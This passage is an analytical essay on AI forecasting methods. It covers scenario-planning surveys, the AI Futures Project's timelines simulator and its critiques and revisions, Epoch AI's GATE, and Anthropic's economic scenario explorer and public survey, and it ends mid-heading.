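Kilian's first questionnaire, *Scenario Mapping*, told people to think about likelihood "in terms of 'plausibility' more than probability", but it attached percentages to the labels, from 5–20% for "very unlikely" to 80–95% for "very likely". The resulting ratings can't be read as probabilities. Advanced AI arriving within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and after more than 40 years got ratings of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43. Only one of the three can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but these ratings add up to 1.51. They support a ranking, with 20 to 40 years first, but they don't show that this period is one and a half times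 as likely as either of the others. The labels also don't cover a 0.4% chance, which is roughly the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI.

Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that scenario planners call a scenario plausible if it can happen, and treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. Planners avoid probabilities so that an organisation does not prepare only for the future it expects. Before the 1973 oil embargo, planners at Shell had worked through a future in which oil-producing states restricted supply, so the company's leaders had already thought about such a crisis when it came.

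People may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants for extreme values of outcomes such as British deaths from coronavirus. Some had to give values that were still "probable", others "plausible" and others "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar values, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. So Kilian's request to think about plausibility may have changed little, and an organiser who wants experts to consider unlikely futures would do better to ask what would surprise them.

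Even without probabilities, planners can use a set of scenarios to test a policy against each future, much as RAND advises governments to do with forecasts. Licensing the builders of frontier AI could work if there are three but would be very hard with dozens, whereas better defences against cyberattacks would help in both cases. CFR's experts are almost evenly split on which of these futures is coming, so measures that help in both look safer. Planners can also watch for signs of which future is approaching. Kilian's early plans included 129 tentative indicators for this purpose, and CFR's seven events could also serve as indicators.

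To decide how much to spend, a planner needs probabilities. A $10 million measure that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth its cost only if the loss is more than 1% likely, and a planner can't tell that from a rating of "unlikely". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, is more useful here. The experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from each risk over five years under two scenarios, including one in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates could be badly wrong, but a planner can at least use them to judge whether a measure is worth its cost.

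## Simulators of AI progress and the judgements inside them

Planners who need a probability for a date can get one from a simulator. This is a model that takes beliefs about AI development as parameters, works forward through time and returns the dates at which AI would reach certain abilities. A widely discussed one comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. (Rob Ward's AI Futures Framework is a separate project.)

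Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and surpasses people during 2027. In one ending companies race ahead, and in the other they slow down. The group thought 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they gave some probability to much later dates. A timelines model supported the story, and in December 2025 the group replaced that model with one that anyone can run on a website.

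### From coding to superintelligence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, until it reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would manage. The date moves later if computing power and staff grow more slowly than they have so far, and earlier if AI speeds up AI research.

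The second stage is about "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, a company can write experiments faster than its computers can run them, so choosing better experiments matters more. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes every human researcher obsolete.

In the third stage AI improves itself, and the model tracks when AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then when it becomes superintelligent. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI first takes 12 months to double how much it speeds up research. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, even an endless series of doublings would take only 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the doublings slow down. With the settings of Eli Lifland,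 one of the forecasters, better taste alone led to slowing doublings in the median case, but the doublings sped up in 38% of the simulations.

The group says that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Length of task AI can do now, and its past growth | METR's tests |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Past growth, with a judgement about when it will slow |
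| Task length that would amount to an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of task length comes sooner than the last | Theoretical argument |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI moved through the human range on other measures |

Judgements about the third input can range widely. Kokotajlo asks whether AI would need to manage tasks that take a month or tasks that take a hundred years.

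### How thousands of runs become one forecast

Visitors can change the inputs with sliders and choose whether the trend in task length accelerates, stays steady or slows. The forecasters give most inputs a range instead of a single value. The computer draws one value from each range, works out the dates that follow, and repeats this thousands of times. If 30% of the runs produce an Automated Coder by 2029, the model's probability of one by then is 30%.

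Some draws are linked. For example, in runs where AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. Without the link, draws for fast and slow progress would cancel out more often, and very fast or very slow futures would look rarer.

With Lifland's input ranges in December 2025, half of the simulation runs produced an Automated Coder by late 2030, and a tenth had not done so by 2062. This spread reflects Lifland's uncertainty about the inputs and assumes the equations are right. The published forecasts also include the forecasters' own adjustments. Lifland's forecast had a median of mid-2032 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved the model's median from 2029 to 2030, even though his intuition favoured earlier dates.

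### The shape of the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long criticism of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave about 45% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. With the median setting, the first doubling took 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from.

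A sensitivity analysis shows how much this matters by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and measuring how much the answer changes. The table does this for the curve without the rest of the model.

| AI's task length goes from | to | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (about six weeks' work) | 29 | 45 |
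| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (about ten years' work) | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 45 | 206 |

The two main forecasters had chosen target task lengths of roughly six weeks and ten years. Switching between these targets changes the forecast date by only eight months on the accelerating curve, compared with 28 months on the steady curve. On the accelerating curve, even an AI that starts with tasks of 15 nanoseconds reaches the target in under four years. Someone who varied only the starting point and the target would think the forecast was robust, when the shape of the curve had largely determined the date. The full simulation was less extreme because some of its runs used steadier curves.

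Titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's past data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached tasks of only a few months. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters liked this demonstration and accepted several other points. They paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems the two critics had raised, along with a few the forecasters found themselves, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

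But Lifland defends the accelerating curve and now thinks it deserved more than 45%. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite task length, and a length that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. Lifland also argues that later doublings should be easier, because going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skill at planning and correcting mistakes, which carries over from one long task to another.

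If one accepts that definition, the first argument shows that the curve has to bend upwards at some point. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the forecast date depends on both. The successor model is still sensitive to whether the trend is assumed to be steady or accelerating. Kokotajlo found that assuming a steady trend moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if task length kept doubling every four months, as it had recently.

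The group's broader reply is that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to start law school, and that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but Titotal's worry was about how much people rely on it, and the group's own revisions lend that worry some support. In December 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's median parameter settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the estimated effect of AI's help with research, and another came from counting the computing power that experiments need. The group says that such changes to the modelling moved its views more than new evidence did.

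### How much AI speeds up coding

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave less weight to task length, partly because people disagreed so much about the curve. It gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes this quantity doubles at regular intervals.

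Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
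|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.7 now | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |

There is some evidence for each of these figures. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in a survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. After a correction for one unusually strong model, this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by almost two years, and better measurements are possible. The full model adds other effects, such as how AI's help affects the growth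 of AI.

The group also estimated the date from task length and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before setting its inputs, and the group admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

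By August, forecasters were making smaller adjustments to the simulation's results. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. Brendan Halstead, who was forecasting with the model for the first time, thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later the dates moved much further. METR had reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as fast, because faster employees still have to wait for their experiments to run. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the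 most aggressive in the group, the model had put the probability of a factor of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then kept the model and its ranges but discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have had a factor as high as 1.7. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. These runs were fast partly because their AI usually had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because most of the remaining runs had grown faster than that. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

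Discarding runs in this way is correct if the model's structure is sound, but a surprise this large is also evidence against that structure. Suppose someone had been 90% sure of the model and gave 10% to a rival in which such a speed-up had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only about 47% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong, but reached no firm conclusions. The 1.7 is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, that range implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4.

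The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, though not necessarily in February, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

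The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. They moved several years later when the new model came out in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. Changes of several years within twelve months suggest that readers should not put much trust in any one month's median.

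### Reasons to expect later dates

Zvi thinks the group has gone a little too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disagrees more, though he had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. He argues that METR's evidence is about AI research, while the forecast is also about AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Many people who expect slow progress think that going from the first to the second depends on things like collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR's report did not test this, so it gives people who expected AI to stall at that point no reason to change their minds.

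This is a strong objection to the forecast about top experts, but a weaker one to the forecast about AI researchers, where Tadepalli's relevant argument is about computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training as a main cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely one. If so, less of the acceleration is due to AI, and the 1.7 is too high.

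Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with AI's work inside companies. In OpenAI's data, the length of real research tasks that its AI could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extensions of METR's trend implied. Naam argues that tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. This argument applies more to the task-length method than to coding uplift, which has had the most weight since August.

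The two sides are partly looking at different companies. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published data in as much detail, while METR's report is about Anthropic. Progress may be faster at Anthropic, or the measures may differ. Comparable figures from all three companies would help to show which.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes another argument, from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The AI Futures model has an input for this, and a user who agrees can raise it to slow the third stage.

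### A simulator of the whole economy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, built GATE, a simulator that also has an interactive page. Unlike the AI Futures model, which simulates research inside a leading AI company, GATE simulates the flow of money through the economy. In the simulation, investment buys computing power, which trains and runs more capable AI. This AI takes over tasks from people, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

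GATE also estimates the arrival of human-level AI differently. It starts from the computing power needed to train it, an estimate based on the human brain, while the AI Futures model extends trends in what AI can do. According to the AI Futures group, GATE's median settings put human-level AI in 2034. GATE is more useful for studying AI's effects on output and investment, but the AI Futures group points out that GATE's makers do not claim to model well what happens after AI automates AI research. The two dates differ because of the choice of method as well as different beliefs about AI.

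### Who checks the models

RAND's review of this field finds that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the models' main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with what happened, as people do with climate and economic models. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

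The AI Futures group does some of this itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. The group deserves credit for publishing a grade that shows its own scenario running ahead of events, but it also chose which measures to count. In August the overall figure was 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how the group combined them. Three months later the group judged AI's speed-up of research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

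Critics such as titotal checked independently and found real errors, but they worked unpaid until the group rewarded them. Complete independence is rare in such a small field. Epoch AI thanks Kokotajlo for feedback on GATE, and Sarma and colleagues thank him for feedback on their review. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of that review.

Another limitation Sarma and colleagues list is that forecasts affect the events they predict. A company that believes a rival will automate research in 2027 may spend more and bring the date forward, while a government that believes the same may step in and push it back. Lifland and colleagues want the date pushed back, and they urge companies to pause or slow down and governments to agree a treaty. If people believe the forecast and follow that advice, the 2027 date will turn out to be wrong.

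Since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the forecast from the politics but makes it harder to check. If companies slow down and a Superhuman AI Researcher has not arrived by 2028, nobody will know for certain whether the model was wrong. The condition also doesn't stop the forecast itself from making companies hurry.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners make forecasts usable as scenarios by deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Their triggers include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI doing more than half of AI research. A government could prepare measures for 2027 and put them into effect only when one of these happens. Zvi similarly advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

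## Anthropic's economic scenario explorer and its survey

In September 2026 Anthropic released the Econ Scenario Explorer, a web page where people answer five questions about AI and see what the US economy would look like in 2030 if their answers were right. These answers are inputs to the model in Korinek and colleagues' working paper, whereas forecasters at the AI Futures Project choose most of their model's inputs themselves. The questions cover the same topics as Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 US adults, so visitors can compare their answers with the public's.

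### The survey and its coding

The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey on its online panel from August 11 to 23, 2026, after three pilots of about 2,000 people each. It weighted the answers to match US adults on age, gender, education, race, region and income. Each respondent got questions about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and the economists used only the 2030 answers in the model.

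The capabilities question listed eight tasks and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The answer options were "already can", by 2027, by 2030, later, never and not sure. From easiest to hardest in respondents' view, the tasks were routine business emails, a small firm's monthly bookkeeping, a personal tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, running and publishing a scientific study, running a profitable online business without staff, and making a Nobel-level discovery. The table shows the answers for four of the tasks.

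| Task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| An online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

Nearly half of respondents thought AI could not yet write a routine email as well as a professional. Some of the disagreement about AI in 2030 therefore comes from disagreement about what it can do in 2026. Opinions may also be changing quickly. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that a September survey of 7,613 adults put the 2030 figure for a Nobel-level discovery at 44%, five points higher than in August.

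The economists then turned each person's answers into five parameters.

| Topic | What respondents judged | How an answer becomes a number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | When AI will manage each of the eight tasks | Each task AI can do by 2030 counts as about 12% of knowledge work | Six tasks, or 71% |
| Adoption | Share of the tasks AI can do for which people will regularly use it at work in 2030 | Midpoint of the chosen band, such as 37% for "25–49%" | 40% |
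| Autonomy | For five of the tasks, whether AI will work alone or with people | 1 for AI alone, ½ for AI with workers checking, 0 for workers with AI's help | 47% |
| Productivity | How long a suitable task takes with AI compared with without it | Logarithm of the speed-up | About a third less time |
| Adjustment | How long a worker displaced by AI in 2030 will need to find a job in a new occupation | The normal ease of changing occupation, times three months, divided by the answer | About eight months |

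Knowledge work here means management, professional, sales and office jobs, which earn about 62% of wages. If someone expects AI to manage seven of the eight tasks, their answer converts to 7/8 × 95% × 62%, or 52% of all work. The 95% allows for knowledge work that people will still do in person. For productivity, finishing in half the time counts as 0.69 and in a quarter of the time as 1.39, twice as much, because a quarter is two halvings.

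Some of these conversions change the meaning of people's answers. The productivity question asked about a task that suits today's AI, but the economists use the answer as the productivity gain in 2030. Respondents who expect AI to become far more useful by then cannot say so. For autonomy, the economists leave out any task that the respondent expects people to do without AI. Someone who thinks AI will write emails on its own and have no part in the other four tasks therefore scores 100%, above the 90% in the extreme scenario.

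The capabilities score is the most doubtful of the five. It gives a Nobel-level discovery the same weight as routine emails, although offices spend far more hours on emails. The survey also asked employed people what share of their own working hours AI could handle by 2030. Among knowledge workers the median was 27%, far below the 71% from the eight tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that surveys about new technology often find this pattern. People may be too optimistic about the safety of their own jobs. But the model needs the share of paid work that AI can do, and the answers about respondents' own hours look closer to that. The eight tasks were chosen to be recognisable and to get steadily harder, which doesn't make them a fair sample of what people do all day.

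### From tasks to the whole economy

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It may chart vital signs by itself, which is automation. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first.

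Each task happens many times a day, and AI does only some of those instances. The share of all work done with AI is therefore the share of tasks AI can do multiplied by how often people use it for those tasks. In the substantial scenario these are 30% and 40%, which makes 12%. AI makes that 12% of work about 57% more productive, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale. Because workers receive 60% of the economy's income, overall productivity rises by about 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or 3%.

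GDP rises by 8.3% in this scenario, and most of the gain comes from capital, meaning the computers, buildings and machines businesses own or rent. When AI takes over a task, the wages a firm used to pay for it go to the owners of the computers. This raises the return on capital, so investors supply more of it, and by 2030 the economy has 13.8% more capital than it would have without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds a little over 5% to output. The economy loses about half a point because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs.

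The model divides workers into two groups. AI changes the tasks of knowledge workers, who hold about 62% of jobs, but not the tasks of everyone else. Cheaper knowledge work raises demand for the second group. For example, faster building designs can lead to more construction projects. Some knowledge workers must therefore change occupation, which happens slowly in the model. Pay for knowledge work also falls gradually, closing half of the gap to its new level each year, so firms lay people off in the meantime.

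The model divides the whole labour market into only two groups, which is very coarse. It classes healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as knowledge workers, yet the explorer lists nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

### Three settings for 2030

The economists chose inputs for three scenarios, partly to cover the range of published estimates. In the table, the months to a new job come from applying the survey's conversion to each scenario's setting.

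| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do × how often people use it | 20% × 20% = 4% | 30% × 40% = 12% | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Months for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | 3 | About 6 | About 13 |
| **GDP above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
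| **GDP growth over the last year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Pay of knowledge workers, against the no-AI path** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Pay of other workers, against the no-AI path** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Share of income going to workers** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost the same because they receive 45% of income instead of 60%. Other workers gain roughly what knowledge workers lose, and nearly all of the added output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could keep knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level by transferring about 9% of GDP to them, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

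Two settings that the five questions don't cover also affect the results considerably. One is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. With a much weaker response, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above its no-AI path instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above. The other is how fast pay adjusts. If knowledge workers' pay fell immediately to the level where firms would keep everyone, it would drop by 42% and almost none of them would lose their jobs. If it hardly adjusted, 24% of them would be unemployed. The economists had mixed evidence on how fast pay adjusts and chose a middle value.

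They also describe a less familiar future that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a weak supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but compensating knowledge workers would use up 84% of the gain, so an economy with fairly ordinary AI could have little left to share.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. That may be optimistic. The three scenarios differ little in GDP until after 2027, so any early signs would have to be in the inputs. On the paper's curves, the share of AI-suited work that people do with AI rises from 10% in mid-2026 to about 12%, 16% or 19% a year later, depending on the scenario. But the starting 10% is a judgement. In a Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI, and the paper lowers that figure because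 those firms use it for only some of their work. An error of a few points in that adjustment would be as large as the differences between the scenarios.

### A typical respondent at 8.6% and at 10%

Korinek and colleagues put GDP about 8% higher for the median respondent in the abstract of their paper and 8.6% higher in their table of survey results. Anthropic gives 10% for the typical respondent on the explorer page. They don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is that the median was taken before running the model for some figures and after for others.

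To get the 8.6% figure, the economists ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, then took the median result. But in the paper's introduction, they describe feeding in the median answer to each question, which needs only one run. The result depends on whether the median is taken before or after running the model, as it does in a probability tree. Suppose three people each estimate how much work AI can do and how much of that work people will use it for.

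| | AI can do | People use it for | Work done with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second person | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Third person | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying the two median answers gives 15%, which none of the three people's answers imply, while the median of their individual results is 10%. The methods would agree if the same person were in the middle on both questions. If the three had answered 20%, 30% and 90% on use, in that order, their results would be 2%, 15% and 81%, and both methods would give 15%. People's answers about AI don't follow the same order from one question to the next this consistently, and someone who expects very capable AI may also expect companies to be slow to use it.

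The paper includes a formula that solves the model without job search. For the public's median answers, it puts GDP about 10.8% above the no-AI path. For the substantial scenario, it gives 8.9%, while the full model gives 8.3% because it counts the output lost while people look for work. Lowering the 10.8% by a similar amount gives roughly 10%, which matches the explorer's figure. The explorer page therefore appears to show the model's result for the median answers, while the paper's table shows the median of the results for individual respondents.

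The two figures also come from different sets of people. The median for each question includes everyone who answered it, but a full run needs all five answers. If half of the 10,980 got the 2030 version, the 8.6% figure excludes about four in ten of them, mostly people who would have been unsure about something. Without the individual answers, nobody can separate this effect from the effect of the order.

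The 8.6% is the right figure for visitors who want to compare their own result with other people's, because the economists calculated it in the same way as the visitors' results. Running the model on median answers is more defensible for pooling the public's knowledge, because people's errors on each question then partly cancel before the model multiplies them together. The difference between 8.6% and 10% is small compared with the range of public views. The middle half of respondents gave answers that imply a GDP gain of 3% to 19%.

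The public's answers also lead to the substantial scenario's GDP from different assumptions. The median respondent expects AI to be able to do nearly as much as in the extreme scenario, but to automate only as large a share of its work as in the modest one. These differences roughly offset each other, so the label "substantial" describes the size of the GDP gain better than the beliefs behind it.

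### How far one answer moves the result

The table uses the same formula to show how much the public's result depends on each answer. It changes one median answer at a time and leaves out the cost of job searches, so the full model would give slightly lower figures.

| Change to the public's median answers | GDP above the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| Adoption of 61%, the upper quartile, instead of 40% | 17% |
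| AI cuts the time on a task by half | 14% |
| AI cuts the time by a fifth | 8% |
| AI saves no time | 5% |
| AI can do 27% of knowledge work, as knowledge workers said of their own hours | 4% |

The rows for a half and a fifth matter because the middle respondent was almost exactly on the boundary between "about half the time" and "a little less time", which the economists code as a fifth less. A handful of people could have moved an ordinary median from one answer to the other. The economists instead spread respondents evenly within each answer band, which puts the median between the two. This is a sensible fix, but the resulting median productivity gain is a value that no respondent could choose.

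Replacing the eight tasks with people's estimates for their own jobs has the largest effect, cutting the gain by almost two-thirds. Both estimates come from the same survey, so whether the public expects something near the substantial scenario depends on which of two questions about AI's abilities the economists use.

In the row for no time saved, the country still becomes 5% richer because of how the model handles automation. Machines take over tasks even when they are no cheaper than people. The wages for those tasks go to the owners of capital, more capital flows in, and output rises while the average wage falls by about 3%. Korinek and colleagues mention that a firm could give a task back to a worker if the machine saved too little, but the formula doesn't include that choice. This probably affects the survey results. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, yet three-quarters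 of the individual runs produced a GDP gain of at least 3%, so many of those respondents apparently still got a scenario with growth.

### What the reviewers objected to

Eighteen economists read an early draft, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below the modest scenario. Several said that AI may raise the return on capital, and several said that pay in the occupations most exposed to AI may diverge from pay elsewhere. The team added both effects. Without them, the drop in workers' share of income and the pay gap between the most exposed occupations and the rest would have been smaller or missing.

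Anthropic lists other unresolved objections and says it plans to address many of them in later versions. One is that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it estimates the cost of losing a job only roughly. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, and a programmer who retrains as an electrician gets an electrician's full pay at once. Korinek and colleagues cite studies that found pay losses of 10% to 20% among displaced workers, mostly those who changed occupation. The extreme scenario's 33.6% rise for other workers is therefore probably too high for anyone who has just joined them.

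Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the number of lawyers rises. The model allows for this only in part. In the model, people use about 5% more of a task when it becomes 10% cheaper, so AI that helps workers still reduces the number needed. Under the paper's formula and the public's median answers, knowledge jobs would grow only if a task that became 10% cheaper attracted more than 20% extra use. Korinek and colleagues say that published estimates range from below 10% to above it. For the reviewers to be right, customers would have to respond very strongly, or AI would have to automate less than the public expects.

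The reviewers disagreed about the scenarios themselves. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects that already show up in data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, describes an essay in which one of the reviewers, Ben Moll, and Alex Imas dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right:

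- automation spreading far faster than it ever has
- people continuing to spend on whatever AI makes cheap
- enough demand for all the extra output
- no cyberattack serious enough to wreck trust and investment
- AI improving itself by automating research

The extreme scenario assumes very fast adoption, and the model leaves out demand shortages and cyberattacks, so two of Moll's conditions can't fail in it. This doesn't rule out 15% growth, but the scenario only shows what follows if most of Moll's conditions hold and doesn't help judge whether they will.

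The last open objection, raised by more than one reviewer, is that the model might instead underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI helps research only by growing the economy and therefore the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. Epoch AI's GATE lets investment and AI progress feed each other, but Anthropic's model can represent self-improving AI only through a higher setting for what AI can do or how much time it saves. Users who expect such a feedback loop have to work out its effects themselves and enter them as answers.

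### Demand, policy, robots and catastrophe

The model calculates output from what the economy can produce and assumes that people will buy it. Nolan points out that workers who lose their jobs normally spend less, which reduces demand and leads to more job losses. Korinek and colleagues agree that their model can't produce this spiral. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where one worker in eight is unemployed, so the 32.4% figure for that scenario is probably too high given its assumptions. The model also leaves out the boom in building data centres, which lowers its estimates because that spending raises GDP now.

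GDP rises in every scenario in the explorer, which is closer to an assumption than to the first finding Anthropic presents it as. The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and falling demand, and without them a technology that saves time or attracts capital has few ways to shrink the economy. Visitors who expect a collapse in AI investment to cause a recession cannot enter that view. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*, the lowest setting is no AI adoption, which leaves the economy on its usual path, and the highest gives an economy 50% larger with nearly 30% unemployment.

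Governments don't react in the model either, even with unemployment at 12%. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark says that growth on this scale would bring in enough tax revenue to give policymakers options that are "unimaginable today". That may be true, but users can't compare those options in the explorer, because it has no settings for taxes, benefits or retraining.

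The economists also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. A central result depends on this omission. In the extreme scenario, other workers' pay rises by a third because AI can't do any of their tasks. Capable robots would reduce that gain and close off the occupations that displaced knowledge workers are supposed to enter.

The model does not include catastrophe. The explorer came out just after several Anthropic researchers had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Gizmodo quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, as putting the chance above 10% over the next decade. Economic models normally leave this risk out, and a growth model would have little to add on the subject. But the explorer shows only futures without such a catastrophe, so a visitor who shares Hubinger's estimate should treat the results as conditional on avoiding one.

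### An AI company modelling its own effects

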